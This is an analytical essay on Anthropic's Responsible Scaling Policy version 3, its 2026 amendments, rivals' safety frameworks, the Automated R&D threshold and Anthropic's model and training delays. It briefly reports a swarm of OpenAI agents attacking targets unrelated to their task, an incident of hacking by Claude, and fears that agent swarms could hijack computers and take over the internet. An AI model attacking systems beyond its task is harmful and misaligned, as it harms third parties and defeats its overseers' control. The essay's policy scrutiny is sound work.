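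In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz separated the broken promise from whether the new policy is better. He wrote that essentially nobody, even among those who think Anthropic should pause, wants it to carry out a pause that makes no sense purely because it had committed to one. He still thought the company had to answer for breaking promises, and for making promises it was inevitably going to break. In a follow-up post, he wrote that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions. He expected the new policy to influence Anthropic somewhat, but gave its exact wording less attention than he normally would because its basic design principle is flexibility.

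The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was more favourable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It welcomed the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. It worried most that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding comparable transparency.

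In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included version 3.0 of the RSP in a list of complaints against Anthropic because that version abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei admitted that the company could have handled some other items on the list better, but he defended the RSP changes as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

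Anthropic followed its own rules for amending the policy and announced the change openly, so it did not violate the RSP. But it broke its word in the ordinary sense, because it had told the public that it would hold back unsafe models whatever its rivals did, and it withdrew that assurance before it had sacrificed much to keep it. GovAI may still be right that admitting this was better than keeping up the appearance of a promise.

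### Amendments since February 2026

Some readers took Appendix A to be a full list of the cases in which Anthropic would pause. In version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover. The clarification adds no obligation, since a company can always choose to pause.

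Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight on 29 April. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of any Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings.

On 26 May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to require a more capable model but less harm. The February threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers models that can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, and damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough.

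With version 3.4, on 8 July, Anthropic stopped giving the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must still see them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some of the information was sensitive and that the company had grown. Fewer people can now notice if the company hides something important from the public, although Anthropic must now disclose each redaction. Version 3.4 was still current on 12 November 2026, when Zinner found nothing on the policy page newer than the August Risk Report.

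At the end of that month, Anthropic used the freedom it had spelled out in April. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed its next large training run.

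## Does the record support the race to the top?

Anthropic's restraint matters much more if other companies copy it, and several have adopted policies that resemble the RSP. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first version, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both name dangerous capabilities and set safeguards for them. At a summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Governments then began to turn the practice into law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

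### How much of this did Anthropic cause?

The resemblance between the frameworks does not show that Anthropic caused it. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could also explain it. METR had developed the idea and was promoting it to the whole industry, and the British government asked leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. OpenAI and Google would probably have published something similar without Anthropic, though perhaps later.

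Some evidence does suggest that Anthropic influenced others. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) called the strategy deeply flawed but granted that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. A critic has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate this effect. Amodei also says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

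Anthropic's later lobbying is harder to count in its favour. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that it had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. His response appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. If this was a change of position, Anthropic's critics probably deserve some of the credit.

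Exceptions have spread as well as safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic added the footnote that let it consider lowering its safeguards if a reckless rival crossed a threshold first. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment. Anthropic's two main rivals had therefore given themselves room to loosen their safeguards well before version 3.0. The order of publication is as much evidence that they copied Anthropic's exception as that they copied its safeguards.

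A newer practice gives a better test because fewer other causes were at work. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Within weeks, according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. This speed suggests that a leading company can put an idea on the agenda, but not whether its rivals will give evaluators the same access.

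### Nine complaints and nine sacrifices

On 19 October 2026, Encode AI's Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of its bill and listed nine company actions that he found hard to reconcile with its stated aims. Amodei replied on X two days later.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
| --- | --- |
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending of computing power on speeding up AI research | This is ordinary business, and it predates his September call to slow down |
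| Version 3.0 of the RSP; a weaker Frontier Compliance Framework, written to supplement the RSP, with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfigured test; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

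Amodei then listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. It had supported SB 53 and export controls on chips, refused to sell to companies based in China, clashed with the US Department of War, and published a policy essay and long safety reports. It had also blocked many biology questions, delayed its Mythos models and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions were costly but thought other considerations had compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

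The Mythos delay is the most impressive item in the record. Constantin reports that Anthropic had the models in February 2026 and kept them from the general public until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it limited access to a few cyber-defence partners. Amodei thinks the company probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

But these examples show only that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. The race to the top also requires rivals to follow, and two of Amodei's own examples suggest the opposite. He says competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology filters as a selling point against it, so in that case weaker safeguards have been a commercial advantage. On export controls, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI is withdrawing its support. SB 53 is the clearest case on the list of Anthropic changing what other companies do,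 and that change came through legislation.

Amodei's defence of the RSP changes is also the weakest part of his reply. Anthropic may well have needed flexibility, but a company that can drop a commitment when it becomes a burden gives outsiders less reason to expect it to make sacrifices later. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, but Anthropic's compliance framework is separate from the RSP, so the state probably cannot enforce the RSP's broader promises.

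### Does leading the race make it faster?

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. In November, he added that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. That claim is hard to reconcile with the comment about second place.

He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, so Anthropic needs more than influence on rivals to justify staying in front. It would need evidence that it has more influence in first place than it would have in second, and that the extra influence is worth the extra speed. Nobody has published an estimate of either.

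*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. Mowshowitz believes that even the best company's safeguards fall far short of what superintelligence requires, which would make this a poor trade. Amodei's position depends on the more hopeful view that careful work can make the risks very small.

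A lead could still give Anthropic time to work on safety later. CA23 interprets the company's strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, pausing to use up its lead on alignment research, and then continuing. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month when the company pauses. Amodei's own statement that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" is only somewhat more encouraging.

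### The Automated R&D threshold

The revised policy faced its first hard test in November 2026, when Anthropic decided that it had met the Automated R&D threshold. Under version 3.4, there are two ways to meet it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

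- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

As in version 2.0, doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at the doubled rate must bring an 81-fold gain.

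Anthropic clarified the threshold in April because readers could have taken version 3.0 to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. That would be easier to reach, since doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In July, it considered a case in which progress without AI tools would have slowed to half its old pace, but the tools double it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The reasoning is sound for that purpose, but the company in this example depends on AI for half of its progress, and humans may find it just as hard to check the work as they would if progress were speeding up.

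Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. The July change fits this prediction, although Anthropic later declared the threshold met.

### A threshold met by forecast

The margin was narrow by summer. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards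 thinking it had not.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and based her conclusion on the public version alone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as development around twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure does not settle the dispute, because the policy's test depends on how the current pace compares with progress made without significant help from AI, and on why the pace rose.

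Anthropic's public position changed quickly while it prepared to sell shares. On 2 November, its amended prospectus said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. A week later, the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 said the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, a second amendment said Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement.

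Acting on a forecast is sensible here, since evidence of faster progress arrives after the research that caused it, but it makes the decision hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. The material METR could not share included forecasts for future models. Competition therefore limits the openness that Anthropic hopes will influence the industry.

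Meeting the threshold probably forced Anthropic to do very little:

- **External review.** The policy makes this compulsory only for a heavily redacted Risk Report on a "highly capable" model, and a forecast about future models does not put any current model in that class.
- **Delay under Appendix A.** With rivals a few months behind, Anthropic is unlikely to have the clear evidence of a lead that would oblige it to delay. The duty to match safer competitors would apply only if it had strong evidence about all of them.
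- **Anthropic's own plans.** Much of the security research, monitoring and alignment testing that the policy calls for was already under way.

Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. Outside review has already gone beyond the minimum, and its terms have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had much more access and the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material.

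### From calling for a slowdown to delaying a model

In September, two months before Anthropic declared the threshold met, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

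Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, and democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said the second needed coordination across the industry, and that some forms of that coordination would require government support, partly for legal reasons. This is a significant limit on the race to the top, because a company can copy an evaluation programme without losing its place but may lose it by slowing down alone.

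*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed with the essay within hours. Trent saw the proposal as a way for Anthropic to protect its position. The quick agreement fits both that reading and a race to the top, since endorsing a slowdown is much easier than starting one.

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights, and that no security incident prompted the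 decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Lifland (2026) put the effect much lower in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and use the improvements when training starts. The delay may still help security, which was the stated reason for it.

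Anthropic will also try its own waiting period, keeping each new frontier model out of research on improving AI for its first 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland was less critical. The group's model suggests that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

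These measures are small compared with what Amodei thinks the law should require, but they are larger than anything the old pause commitment is known to have produced. The best-documented delay while that commitment was in force was the extra week of testing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under version 3, Anthropic has held back Mythos for months and postponed a training run without any rule requiring it. The models had also become much more dangerous by then, so the comparison does not show that the new policy works better. But it is evidence against the simplest fear about version 3.0, that Anthropic would stop delaying anything once it was free to go ahead.

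Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the latest delay was announced, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors view delays, but it would mildly reassure a rival deciding whether to postpone its own training run.
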